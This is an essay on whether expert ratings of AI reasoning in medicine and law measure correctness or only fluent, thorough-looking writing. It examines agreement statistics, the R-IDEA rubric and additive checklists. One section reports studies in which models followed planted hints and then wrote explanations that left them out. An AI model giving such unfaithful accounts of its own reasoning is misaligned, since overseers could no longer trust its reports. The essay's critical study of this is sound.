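# Expert ratings of AI reasoning: whether they track correctness or the look of expertise

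## What experts rate when they rate an AI's reasoning

A large language model writes text by predicting what should come next, based on a very large body of earlier text. When given a medical or legal question, it usually produces an answer and an explanation. Researchers now often ask physicians, lawyers and mathematicians to score those explanations, and report the scores as evidence of how well the model reasons. In one recent study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, physicians rated answers to primary-care cases from Kenya. The answers came from five models and from human clinicians, and the physicians rated them on eleven qualities, including logical consistency. Every model had an estimated probability above 0.9 of a high rating on each of the eleven, while the clinicians fell below 0.5 on several. It is unclear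 how much of such a score comes from correct reasoning and how much from text that looks like correct reasoning.

Suppose a man of 60 who has had gout before comes to a clinic with a fever and a hot, swollen knee. The knee is infected, and an infection can destroy a joint within days. A sample of fluid from the joint would show bacteria, but his doctor first describes the case to a model. It replies in four steps that only one joint hurts, the pain came on overnight, the patient has a history of gout, and gout can itself cause a fever. It concludes that this is another attack and recommends an anti-inflammatory drug. All four steps are true, but the answer never addresses infection. A rater who notices this will mark the reasoning down hard, while one on the two-hundredth answer of the week may see only true statements in a sensible order and give it 4 out of 5.

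### The answer, the explanation and the computation

Outcome grading scores only the final answer against a known correct one. Process grading scores the steps or explanation that lead to the answer. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives instructions for both. They are written for an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, but a human rater could use them just as well. For correctness, the grader looks only at the option the model chose and gives 1 or 0. For reasoning, the grader gives 0 to 5, where 5 means fully correct, clear, logically sound and well supported. The gout answer earns 0 for correctness. For reasoning, it could plausibly earn a 2 (major flaws, missing key steps) or a 4 (mostly correct, minor omissions), depending on how much the infection matters to the grader. The reasoning scale also combines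 clarity with correctness, so a clear but wrong explanation can get the same score as a correct but confusing one.

Experts read either a rationale, which is the explanation a model gives a reader for its answer, or a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working, before it answers. Neither is necessarily an accurate report of how the model reached its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a hint such as "the answer is C" into a question. Models usually followed the hint and then wrote a derivation that left it out. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint about 25% and 39% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each written step changed a small model's chance of reaching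 its final answer. In one trace, a sentence of self-doubt left that chance unchanged, while a nearly identical sentence raised it from about 52% to 94%. Even models that the researchers trained to find the steps that mattered were poor at finding them in correct solutions.

An expert who rates a rationale is therefore judging a piece of writing. It may still be medically sound, and a doctor can check it and learn from it whatever happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues discuss this argument and accept that on hard problems the written steps may be part of the computation. They criticize people who rely on the text without checking it. Of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample, 14 based central claims on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning.

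### Three ways of giving a score

The quickest method is for an expert to read the answer and score their overall impression. For *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset about which Indian statutes apply to a case, legal experts scored the explanations of several models. The averages ranged from 3.16 for Llama-3.1-70B to 3.91 for GPT-4, and scores of 1 and 2 were rare. Such scores don't show what the experts liked. Sometimes experts explicitly judge a model against their own way of thinking. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study on low-back pain, clinicians gave three reasoning models median ratings between "competent" and "proficient", then noted where the models departed from expert reasoning, which mostly concerned intuition.

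A rubric is a list of criteria with points, fixed before grading. A rubric for the swollen knee might give two points for raising infection, two for asking for a fluid sample and one for mentioning the history of gout. The gout answer would then get 1 out of 5, however well it was written. The score depends largely on what the rubric's author chose to include, so an answer may lose no points for a serious error that the author did not foresee.

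In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers, and many such choices produce a ranking. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, describes a test in which practising attorneys graded answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. This is a strong result for pairwise comparison, but the problem was rather easy. The researchers had produced the levels by prompting, so every aspect of quality rose and fell together, whereas real answers tend to be better in some respects and worse in others. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the answers is correct, since a rater comparing two wrong diagnoses still has to pick one.

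### Why rate reasoning, and what can go wrong

A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and outcome grading gives its correct guesses full marks. It also gives full marks to a model that has memorized the question from its training text. Reading the explanation can expose both problems. Physicians who read the explanations behind correct diagnoses by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images, found faults that an answer key would miss. Many tasks, such as writing a legal memo or planning treatment for a particular patient's bad back, have no answer key, so graders have to judge the work itself.

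The worry is legible imitation, which is text that reads like expert reasoning whether or not it is correct. Language models learn from a great deal of expert writing and can reproduce its form even when the content is wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) says that model outputs have high face validity because they often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines face validity as whether a test appears on its surface to represent what it is meant to measure.

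Some studies explicitly ask experts to rate how plausible an AI's reasoning looks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, had three radiologists score four models' explanations for "authenticity", defined as clinical plausibility and realism. Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5 Pro scored highest. The researchers measured accuracy separately, on two tasks. In the first, the models read verbal descriptions of thyroid nodules, and the standard was the category that experienced radiologists had assigned. Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5 Pro tied for first at 96%. In the second, the models read descriptors that a machine-learning program had derived from the images, and the standard was whether tissue showed the nodule to be malignant. Gemini-2.5 Pro led with 78%, and Grok-3 came last with about 64%. Four models are too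 few to support a strong conclusion, and the tasks differed in their input as well as their standard. Still, Grok-3's results show that a model can score near the top for plausibility and do badly at identifying malignancy.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also tested how people respond to fluent wrong advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They gave people hard two-choice questions on science, logic and probability and let them discuss a few with a chatbot, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a reliable assistant far more than an unreliable one (67% against 21% of the time). Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right did no better, at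 38%. These participants were not specialists in the subjects, so the percentages do not carry over to experts judging answers in their own field. But experts who score open-ended answers also rarely find out which of their scores were mistaken.

The argument so far has assumed that there is a correct answer to compare ratings with, which is doubtful in some fields. On an unsettled point of law, a good argument may simply be one that competent lawyers and judges accept as good. If so, law professors who prefer a model's answers to their colleagues', as some did in a recent study, are applying the standard that defines a good argument. This seems right for only part of legal work, since whether a cited case exists is a fact that doesn't depend on lawyers' approval. Even where there is no answer key, ratings can be tested. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows its checks from economists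 who survey people about what they would pay for things that have no market price. Those economists check whether different measures of the same value agree and whether answers change as theory predicts. Similarly, a lawyer's rating of an argument should drop if someone replaces its key precedent with an irrelevant one.

### Agreement is not correctness

Reports of expert ratings tend to conflate three questions: whether the raters agree with each other, whether their ratings follow correctness, and what happens when developers select or train models on the ratings, so that whatever pleases raters becomes more common. Researchers can measure agreement from the scores alone. They need an independent standard to learn whether ratings follow correctness, and they need to compare models before and after to learn the effects of selection or training.

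Reliability is how consistent scores stay when the rater or the occasion changes. Validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook point that high validity requires high reliability, but high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity. For example, two raters who give a 5 to any answer with numbered steps and a firm conclusion will agree perfectly on such answers, including the gout answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

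The usual measure of reliability between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond what chance would give. Take two physicians who each read the same 100 rationales and call each one sound or flawed:

| | Physician B: sound | Physician B: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: sound** | 40 | 10 |
| **Physician A: flawed** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each calls half of the rationales sound, so two people tossing coins would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

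kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

If the physicians read 100 rationales from a better model, they might agree that 78 are sound and 2 are flawed, and split on the other 20, with each calling 10 of those sound. They would again agree on 80, but each would now call 88 sound. Two people who did that at random would agree on about 79 (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789), so kappa would fall to (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05. Statisticians call this drop in kappa without a drop in agreement the kappa paradox.

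Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe alternatives to kappa in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Krippendorff's alpha, which belongs to the same family as kappa, works with any number of raters and with missing scores, but it also drops when nearly all the scores are alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the raters, so it also tends to be low when the answers hardly vary. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as the ratings become lopsided. AC1 is 0.60 for the first set of rationales, the same as kappa, and about 0.75 for the lopsided set. AC2 is the version for ordered scales such as 1 to 5, and it counts close scores as partial agreement.

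These gaps appear in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* calculated both statistics from the same psychiatric diagnoses, and one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. A popular scale labels these values "moderate" and "substantial", although Geijer and colleagues warn that the labels are meant for kappa and do not suit AC1.

Agreement between raters ranges from modest to very high across studies of AI answers. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, two assessors who scored the quality of diagnostic reasoning about blistering diseases of the mouth reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more than small ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two cancer nurses who scored answers for correctness reached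 only 0.466. The nurses' combined ratings also ranked the models differently from an exam with an answer key. Qwen was second on the ratings and last on the exam, while ChatGPT tied for last on the ratings and was second on the exam. The exam and the nursing cases call for different skills, and the models gave answers without explanations, so the mismatch does not show that the nurses rated poorly, but it does show that one kind of score may be a poor guide to another.

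### Six rheumatologists and GPT-4

*Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* (Madrid-García, Rosales-Rosado et al., 2023) tested models that are now long out of date, but it is still a very good example of how agreement figures can mislead. The study used 143 multiple-choice questions from the Spanish exam for entry to specialist medical training, with "Justify your answer" added to each. GPT-4 got 134 right (93.7%) and the older ChatGPT model got 95 (66.4%). Six rheumatologists then scored the clinical reasoning in every response from 1 to 5.

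| Agreement among the six evaluators | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.225 | 0.624 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.924 | 0.759 |

The evaluators hardly agreed about GPT-4 and agreed much more about ChatGPT when agreement is measured by alpha. AC2 shows the opposite pattern for the same ratings. GPT-4's scores were mostly near the top of the scale. Five of the six evaluators gave 5 more often than any other score, and 4s and 5s made up roughly 87% to 94% of the scores. ChatGPT's mistakes spread its scores out, so the evaluators could agree on which answers were better or worse.

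Both figures are correct, but they bear on different uses of the ratings. The AC2 of 0.924 suggests that the rheumatologists agreed in broadly approving of GPT-4's explanations, but the alpha of 0.225 is too low for anyone to use the scores to tell its better explanations from its worse ones. A paper that reported only one figure would mislead readers about the other use.

The scoring scale also mixes outcome and process, a problem that no agreement statistic would reveal. A wrong answer could get at most 3, for acceptable reasoning, and a right answer with poor reasoning also got 3. Because 94% of its answers were right, GPT-4 was nearly certain to get high reasoning scores before anyone read its reasoning. The scores were therefore bound to follow correctness to some degree, and they cannot show whether the rheumatologists would have caught the wrong answers from the explanations alone.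 Madrid-García and colleagues doubted that students would, writing that the erroneous responses came with "comprehensive and seemingly accurate elaboration".

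## A clinical reasoning score that put GPT-4 above physicians

The Revised-IDEA score, or R-IDEA, is a ten-point rubric for the reasoning doctors write in a patient's notes. Physicians in New York developed it so that senior doctors could give trainees feedback. A team in Boston later used it to compare GPT-4 with physicians, and GPT-4 got the highest scores. Unlike the scale the six rheumatologists used, R-IDEA has no points for a right answer.

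### What earns the ten points

A doctor who admits a patient to hospital writes a note assessing what is probably wrong and why. *The IDEA Assessment Tool*, a rubric for medical students' notes, did not describe in detail what each score meant. In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues set out to make the rubric more exact. Four physicians read 90 notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) and fellows (who are further along), discussed where their ratings differed, and wrote a description for each score. Part of the resulting tool covers the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

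| Part of the note | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the case | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and terms that classify the problem, such as "monoarticular" for a single joint |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its order is only implied, or if it gives a broad category such as "cardiac"; 2 if the note names the diagnoses and ranks them |
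| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding about at least one alternative, 2 for two or more |

The model-written assessment of the man with the infected knee concluded that he had gout. It mentions his history of gout, the painful joint and the overnight onset, which earns three points for the summary, or four if it uses a word like "monoarticular". It gets another two points for supporting gout with at least two findings. It gets none for the differential or the alternatives, so the total is 5 or 6, and Schaye and colleagues set 6 as the threshold for high-quality documentation.

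Now suppose the model adds, "Infection is less likely, because he has no wound near the knee and no recent surgery on it." The assessment ranks two diagnoses and gives two findings against infection, so it can score 10. This is better, because a doctor who reads it will at least think about infection. But the diagnosis is still wrong, and the patient would still get the wrong drug.

The developers knew about this limit. They had only the notes, not the patients' full charts, so their panel "was not reviewing for accuracy". They expected a supervisor using the rubric in practice to judge accuracy as well.

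R-IDEA is quite a reliable measure of what is written in a note. Three physicians who scored the same 50 notes reached an ICC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 when the panel first tried the older rubric on 15 notes. Real notes left plenty of room for improvement, averaging 5.75 across 252 notes, with only 53% reaching 6. Trainees did worst at explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2. Schaye and colleagues had too few trainees to test whether the scores were related to other measures of skill.

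### GPT-4 against 39 physicians

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) used 20 simulated cases with common complaints such as headache, cough and chest pain. Each case had four stages: the first complaint and vital signs, further questions to the patient, the physical exam, and test results. Twenty-one attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 18 residents each worked through one case and had to write and justify a differential diagnosis at every stage. GPT-4 received the same instructions for all 20 cases, in August 2023 according to HealthDay (2024).

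Healio's *ChatGPT demonstrates greater clinical reasoning vs. physicians* (2024) gives the scores in detail, and MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the error rates:

| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Range of the middle half of scores | 9–10 | 6–10 | 4–9 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8 or more | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
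| Responses containing incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The three groups were about equally accurate in their diagnoses. They also included "cannot-miss" diagnoses about equally often. These are conditions that would be dangerous to overlook, like the infection in the knee.

GPT-4 ranks first on R-IDEA score, attendings second and residents last, but the order reverses exactly when the groups are ranked by how rarely their reasoning was incorrect. This is thin evidence that the score favors confident, wrong answers, because an exact reversal of three groups would happen by chance one time in six. The counts are also small. A later paper gives the group sizes as 80 responses from GPT-4, 80 from attendings and 72 from residents, so the error rates correspond to about 11, 10 and 2 responses, a difference of only one between GPT-4 and the attendings.

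Only the residents stood out for making fewer errors, and that may be because they wrote less. A quarter of their responses scored 4 or below, and a good summary alone can earn a 4. A response that explains nothing contains few claims that could be wrong, so it would be fairer to count errors per statement than per response. GPT-4's habit of writing everything out could explain both its high scores and its errors, even if no rater was fooled.

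The figures do show that incorrect reasoning lowered GPT-4's scores very little. If about 99% of its 80 responses scored 8 or more, so did at least ten of the 11 that contained incorrect reasoning. Adam Rodman, the letter's corresponding author, told Healio that these errors were "all minor examples", some so small that raising them would be nitpicking. If so, physicians scoring on overall impression might also have given these responses high marks. But a serious error would not necessarily have lowered a score more, because the rubric has no deduction for errors, whatever their size.

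Rodman described the main outcome to Healio as "the presence of clinical reasoning", which accurately describes what R-IDEA measures. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), the hospital's news release, quotes a stronger claim from Rodman, that AI shows "real reasoning—maybe better reasoning than people". The R-IDEA scores can't support "better", because GPT-4 led on how fully it set out its reasoning, not on whether the reasoning was right.

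### When nearly every answer gets full marks

Several of the same researchers later gave the 20 cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report that 78 of o1-preview's 80 responses (98%) got a perfect 10. They compared this with the earlier results, in which GPT-4 got a perfect score on 47 of 80 responses (59%), attendings on 28 of 80 (35%) and residents on 16 of 72 (22%).

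In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the paper, two physicians scored the o1-preview responses and a third settled any differences. The first two agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa usually drops when scores are this lopsided, but it stayed high here because the two largely agreed about the few responses that fell short. The 0.89 therefore depends on a handful of responses, and doesn't show much about whether the raters could tell a good response from a very good one.

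The scores don't distinguish them either, because of a ceiling effect. When nearly every answer gets the maximum, the scale no longer separates the better ones from the rest. GPT-4's median was already 10, so o1-preview could improve only by scoring 10 more often. A newer model could improve on only two of o1-preview's 80 responses. A perfect score also doesn't establish how good the content is. At the first stage of each case, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. The large rise in perfect scores came without a clear gain in spotting dangerous conditions, though this comparison used only 18 cases and could easily have missed a modest improvement.

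allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* about the paper, objects that most of its experiments compared new model answers with physicians' scores from earlier studies. The letter says that both the cases and the graders had changed. For R-IDEA the cases were the same, so only the second half of the objection applies. It is still a reasonable worry, because graders can differ in how strict they are, and the two physicians scored only o1-preview's responses.

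A small study from Turkey shows how much R-IDEA results can vary between settings. Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, gave ten cases of joint and back pain to ten junior residents and two versions of GPT-4. Two rheumatologists scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Ordinary GPT-4 had a median score of 7.5, and a version that the researchers gave clinical guidelines had 8.5. The residents' median was 7.0, not significantly lower than ordinary GPT-4's. The gap between GPT-4's 7.5 here and its 10 in Boston doesn't show that the Boston raters were lenient, because the cases and questions were different. For the same reason, R-IDEA scores from one study are a poor standard for judging scores from another.

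### How much of the score lies in the wording

Reading notes takes time, so the New York team tried to automate the scoring. Their attempts give some idea of how far a rating depends on particular words. Schaye, Guzman and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Automated Assessment*, left out the summary and predicted whether a note would get at least three of the other six points. Their final software used three counts:

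- how many different diseases the note named
- how many times it used any of 91 phrases such as "most likely", "consistent with" and "high suspicion"
- how many of those phrases stood within five words of a disease

The software ranked a high-quality note above a low-quality one about 88% of the time. On 205 new notes, its ratings agreed with a physician's at a kappa of 0.67. But it could not check whether the diseases fit the patient, so "most likely gout, less consistent with infection" and "most likely infection, less consistent with gout" produce identical counts.

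In a later study covering New York University and the University of Cincinnati, *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), raters marked the diagnoses in 700 notes, along with the words that ranked them and the words that linked them to findings. The team trained software to find these items and then scored the differential by a simple rule. A note with fewer than two diagnoses got 0, a note with two diagnoses and some ranking language got 2, and anything else got 1. On 92 new notes from Cincinnati, this method reached F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.80. (F1 combines the share of cases software finds with the share of its finds that are right, and 1 is perfect.) These scores are not very surprising, because the rule closely follows the rubric, under which physicians also check whether the note names diagnoses and ranks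 them.

The team could not predict scores for the explanations well from the marked words and gave up on that approach. Language models trained on clinical text did better, but only at separating notes with full marks from the rest. Given one note of each kind, the best model ranked them correctly about 85% of the time in New York, and another model did so 75% of the time in Cincinnati. The team considered the summary, which carries four of the ten points, too complex to attempt. So wording seems to account for much of the differential score and less of the explanation score, and these studies don't show how much it matters for the summary.

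A rating that software can predict from wording may still reflect good thinking. A resident who has never considered infection can't explain why it is unlikely, so the phrase "less consistent with infection" in a resident's note is decent evidence of thought. It is weaker evidence in a language model's text, where it may only imitate how clinicians write. One could test this by keeping a response's wording and replacing its findings with irrelevant ones, as with the swapped precedent in a legal argument. A rating that depends on content should then drop, even though the software's three counts would stay the same.

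### Documentation as a clinical skill

Defenders of R-IDEA can reply that writing down one's reasoning is part of being a good doctor. American training standards for internal medicine include "effective communication of clinical reasoning" in medical records. The doctor on the next shift may know the man with the swollen knee only from his notes. If the first doctor wrote that gout is most likely and explained why infection is not, the next doctor can question the explanation and order a fluid sample. A note that reads only "gout" gives the next doctor much less to question. Schaye and colleagues add in a 2025 study that poor documentation can reflect poor reasoning. They also report that researchers suspect a link between poor documentation and diagnostic errors, but present this as a hypothesis.

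Some evidence suggests that the score follows skill. When the team ran the 2022 software on 9,591 notes by 295 residents, it classed 27% of first-year residents' notes as high quality, 31% of second-year residents' and 39% of third-year residents'. A measure of clinical reasoning should rise with training, but so should a measure of note-writing, since residents get a lot of practice at both. In Boston, the attendings had a higher median score than the residents but made more errors, so R-IDEA scores can rise with experience even when errors don't fall.

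Rodman told Healio that another reason to use a scale like this is that clinical reasoning often has no single right answer, even when the final diagnosis is known. Two good doctors may order tests in a different sequence or weigh a risk differently. Medical educators have worked for years on how to assess students under these conditions, so it makes sense to borrow their methods. The Boston team measured diagnostic accuracy and errors separately, so readers could see where the results differed.

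This is a good defense of R-IDEA for its original purpose, where a supervisor who knows the patient can correct medical errors as well as the note. It also supports the claim that GPT-4 documents its reasoning more fully than most physicians do, which could be useful in a hospital. But the score still does not measure whether the reasoning is correct.

Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues report in *Increasing Feedback on Residents Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning* that New York residents who could see their automated feedback planned to make their differentials more explicit, add supporting evidence and include more alternatives. These are good habits, but they also earn points. If scores rose afterwards, the team would still need to check the patients' final diagnoses to learn whether the residents had become better at diagnosis.

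## Checklists that give points for every item listed

On R-IDEA, a doctor earns no more points for findings about the alternative diagnoses after the first two. Many other medical rubrics are longer checklists that give a point for each useful question, test or treatment an answer mentions. Medical schools used such checklists for decades before anyone applied them to language models, and found that thorough candidates could outscore better doctors.

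### When experienced doctors score below trainees

In the 1960s, medical examiners began to use paper simulations called patient management problems. The candidate read a patient's first complaint and then chose what to ask, examine and order, one step at a time. Each action carried a score, and examiners treated the total as a measure of clinical reasoning. In *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) report that experts took different routes through the same problem and disagreed about how much credit each decision deserved. They also report correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between performance on one problem and performance on the next. According to *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors, and the method fell out of favor.

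An experienced doctor who sees a hot, swollen knee and a fever may go straight to the fluid sample, because few other questions would change that decision. A student who does not yet know which questions matter asks all of them and gets a checklist point for each.

The same thing can happen in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where candidates move between stations, actors play the patients, and examiners tick off what each candidate does. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, residents and practicing family physicians. The family physicians got the best overall ratings from examiners but the worst checklist scores. Later studies found that in some examinations checklist scores rise with training about as much as overall ratings do, so a lot seems to depend on what a particular checklist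 contains. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out that doctors often disagree about what a checklist should contain.

One remedy was the key-feature test, which uses a short case and scores only the few decisions that matter most. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth note that such tests mainly measure the decision a candidate reaches. Examiners had made scoring fairer partly by no longer grading how candidates reached their decisions.

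### How o1-preview scored 89% and physicians 34%

The most quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues comes from five cases about management (decisions about tests and treatment). OpenAI's o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4, and 34% for physicians with only their usual resources. The last three figures come from an earlier randomized trial with 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

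The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team made the rubrics. The cases came from "Grey Matters", a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. For each case, two generalists, two specialists and a member of the study team agreed on a list of reasonable answers and assigned points to each.

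The trial's supplement prints one of the five rubrics. A woman of 72 has brief spells of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, after an operation on her gallbladder. The 23 points fall into these groups:

| What earns the points | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a full-dose blood thinner | 2 |
| Choosing a suitable one | 3 |
| Sending her home with a heart monitor of a suitable type | 2 |
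| Naming early tests and treatments, such as a thyroid test | 4 |
| Naming factors in the blood-thinner decision, such as her stroke risk and her own preference | 7 |
| Naming factors in the choice of monitor, such as cost | 2 |
| Naming uses for the monitor's results | 3 |

An answer can earn 7 points for the three main choices and another 16 for things it names. No item subtracts points. Some lists have a cap. For example, an answer can get at most 3 points from one list of five factors.

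The supplement also includes the answers of two physicians, who scored 21 and 8. They chose the same type of drug and the same monitor, but disagreed about whether to start the blood thinner at all, which was worth 2 points. The other 11 points of the difference came from tests, factors and uses that the first physician listed and the second did not. The first physician also wanted two more blood tests for heart problems. These couldn't add points, because the answer already named enough tests to reach the cap, but no points were deducted for them.

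GPT-4's answer to this case shows a more serious gap in the rubric. The answer supports its choice of drug by citing stage II kidney disease, which the case never mentions. The rubric gives 3 points for a suitable drug and deducts nothing for an invented illness. The answer did lose 2 points elsewhere, because it was noncommittal about whether the woman should start a blood thinner and the rubric requires a "yes".

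Goh and colleagues acknowledged much of this, writing that a higher score "reflects a more comprehensive answer" and that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. The physicians' 34% therefore means that they wrote down about a third of what the panels thought worth mentioning, not that they handled only a third of the cases properly.

### How a deduction can change the order

Suppose a rubric for the man with the swollen knee gives one point for each of ten useful steps, including the fluid sample, blood cultures, antibiotics once the sample is taken, a call to a surgeon, an X-ray and several routine blood tests. A focused doctor names only the first four, while an exhaustive plan includes nine of the ten and six tests the man doesn't need, such as a genetic panel and a whole-body scan.

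| | Focused plan | Exhaustive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Useful steps named | 4 | 9 |
| Needless tests named | 0 | 6 |
| Score with no deductions | 4 | 9 |
| Score with half a point off per needless test | 4 | 6 |
| Score with one point off per needless test | 4 | 3 |

With no deductions, the exhaustive plan wins easily. It still wins with a deduction of half a point for each needless test, but loses with a deduction of a full point. The ranking reverses once the deduction exceeds five-sixths of a point, and nothing about the patient gives the rubric's author a reason to choose a number above or below that. The scores in the table also don't depend on the order of the steps. If the exhaustive plan puts the fluid sample fifteenth, after the whole-body scan, it gets the same score, though the man could lose his knee because of the delay.

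The management trial's team chose not to penalize wrong answers, in line with established medical exams in the United States and Britain, because they wanted easily interpreted results and a rubric that rewarded appropriate decisions. This choice is reasonable when all the candidates are doctors with the same hour to write, but harder to defend when one candidate is a model that can produce a long list in very little time.

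The team separately rated how harmful the answers could be. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on the rubric than those without it, but about the same share of their answers carried a risk of severe harm (7.7%, compared with 7.5% without GPT-4).

### Checking a published objection

allenlimd, the critic whose letter to *Science* also questioned the R-IDEA comparison, argues that the 89% measures enumeration more than reasoning. The letter's main example is a Grey Matters question about unexplained weight loss, which has 22 items worth 19 points in total. No item subtracts anything, and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns the same single point as checking whether the patient has enough to eat.

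The heart-rhythm case supports the general point that the rubrics add points and never subtract them. But it caps how much a long list can earn, and the weight-loss question has fewer points than items, so some of its items cannot add a full point. The letter notes one exception, a question that gives zero for clearly wrong antibiotic treatment. The letter's introduction on allenlimd's website is less precise and describes the 22 items as if they made up the whole management rubric.

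allenlimd's second example is a plan with more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Physicians rated it "helpful", one step below full marks. The plan is real. In the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, it runs to 30 lines of tests and four specialist consultations. The letter mentions a bone marrow biopsy among the excesses but leaves out that o1-preview suggested it only if other findings pointed to leukemia.

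This example also comes from a different experiment, in which o1-preview proposed tests for published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians scored each plan 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with what the patient's doctors had done. That scale doesn't deduct points for unnecessary tests either, but a long list did not guarantee a good score. In another case, o1-preview listed 20 tests and got 0 because it left out the blood ammonia test that was needed. Overall, 87.5% of the plans got full marks. The two physicians gave the same score 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because so many of the scores were 2.

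The third complaint, that the physicians' scores came from earlier studies, applies to Grey Matters much as it does to R-IDEA. The cases and rubrics were the same, and o1-preview got the same prompt as GPT-4, but the graders were different. In the trial, graders scored GPT-4's answers mixed in with the physicians' without knowing which were which. The later graders scored only o1-preview's answers, so they could not have been blind in the same way.

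The physicians also had only an hour for up to five cases, and those without GPT-4 spent about eleven and a half minutes on each. One of them answered the first heart-rhythm question in a couple of lines of abbreviations. That may be typical of how busy doctors write, but it is a poor measure of everything they would consider.

In the trial data, responses scored about 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra 100 characters. When the team adjusted for length, the advantage of physicians with GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. o1-preview led the unassisted physicians by about 48 points in the statistical model, and at the same rate it would need some 16,000 extra characters per case to gain that much from length alone. This extrapolation is crude, since a model may fit more items that earn points into each sentence than a physician does, but it suggests that length explains only part of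 the gap.

GPT-4's score of 42% supports the same conclusion. If the rubric simply favored models, GPT-4 should also have had a large lead over the physicians, but its lead was small. However, GPT-4's printed answers are fairly short, so o1-preview may have gained from both better knowledge and longer lists. Researchers could separate these two effects by cutting o1-preview's answers to the length of the physicians' and having the same graders score both.

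### Rubrics that fix the length of the answer

If long lists explain most of the lead, it should shrink when everyone has to give the same number of items. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial by the same team, comes close to testing this. In it, 50 physicians were asked to work through six cases. For each case they had to name three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

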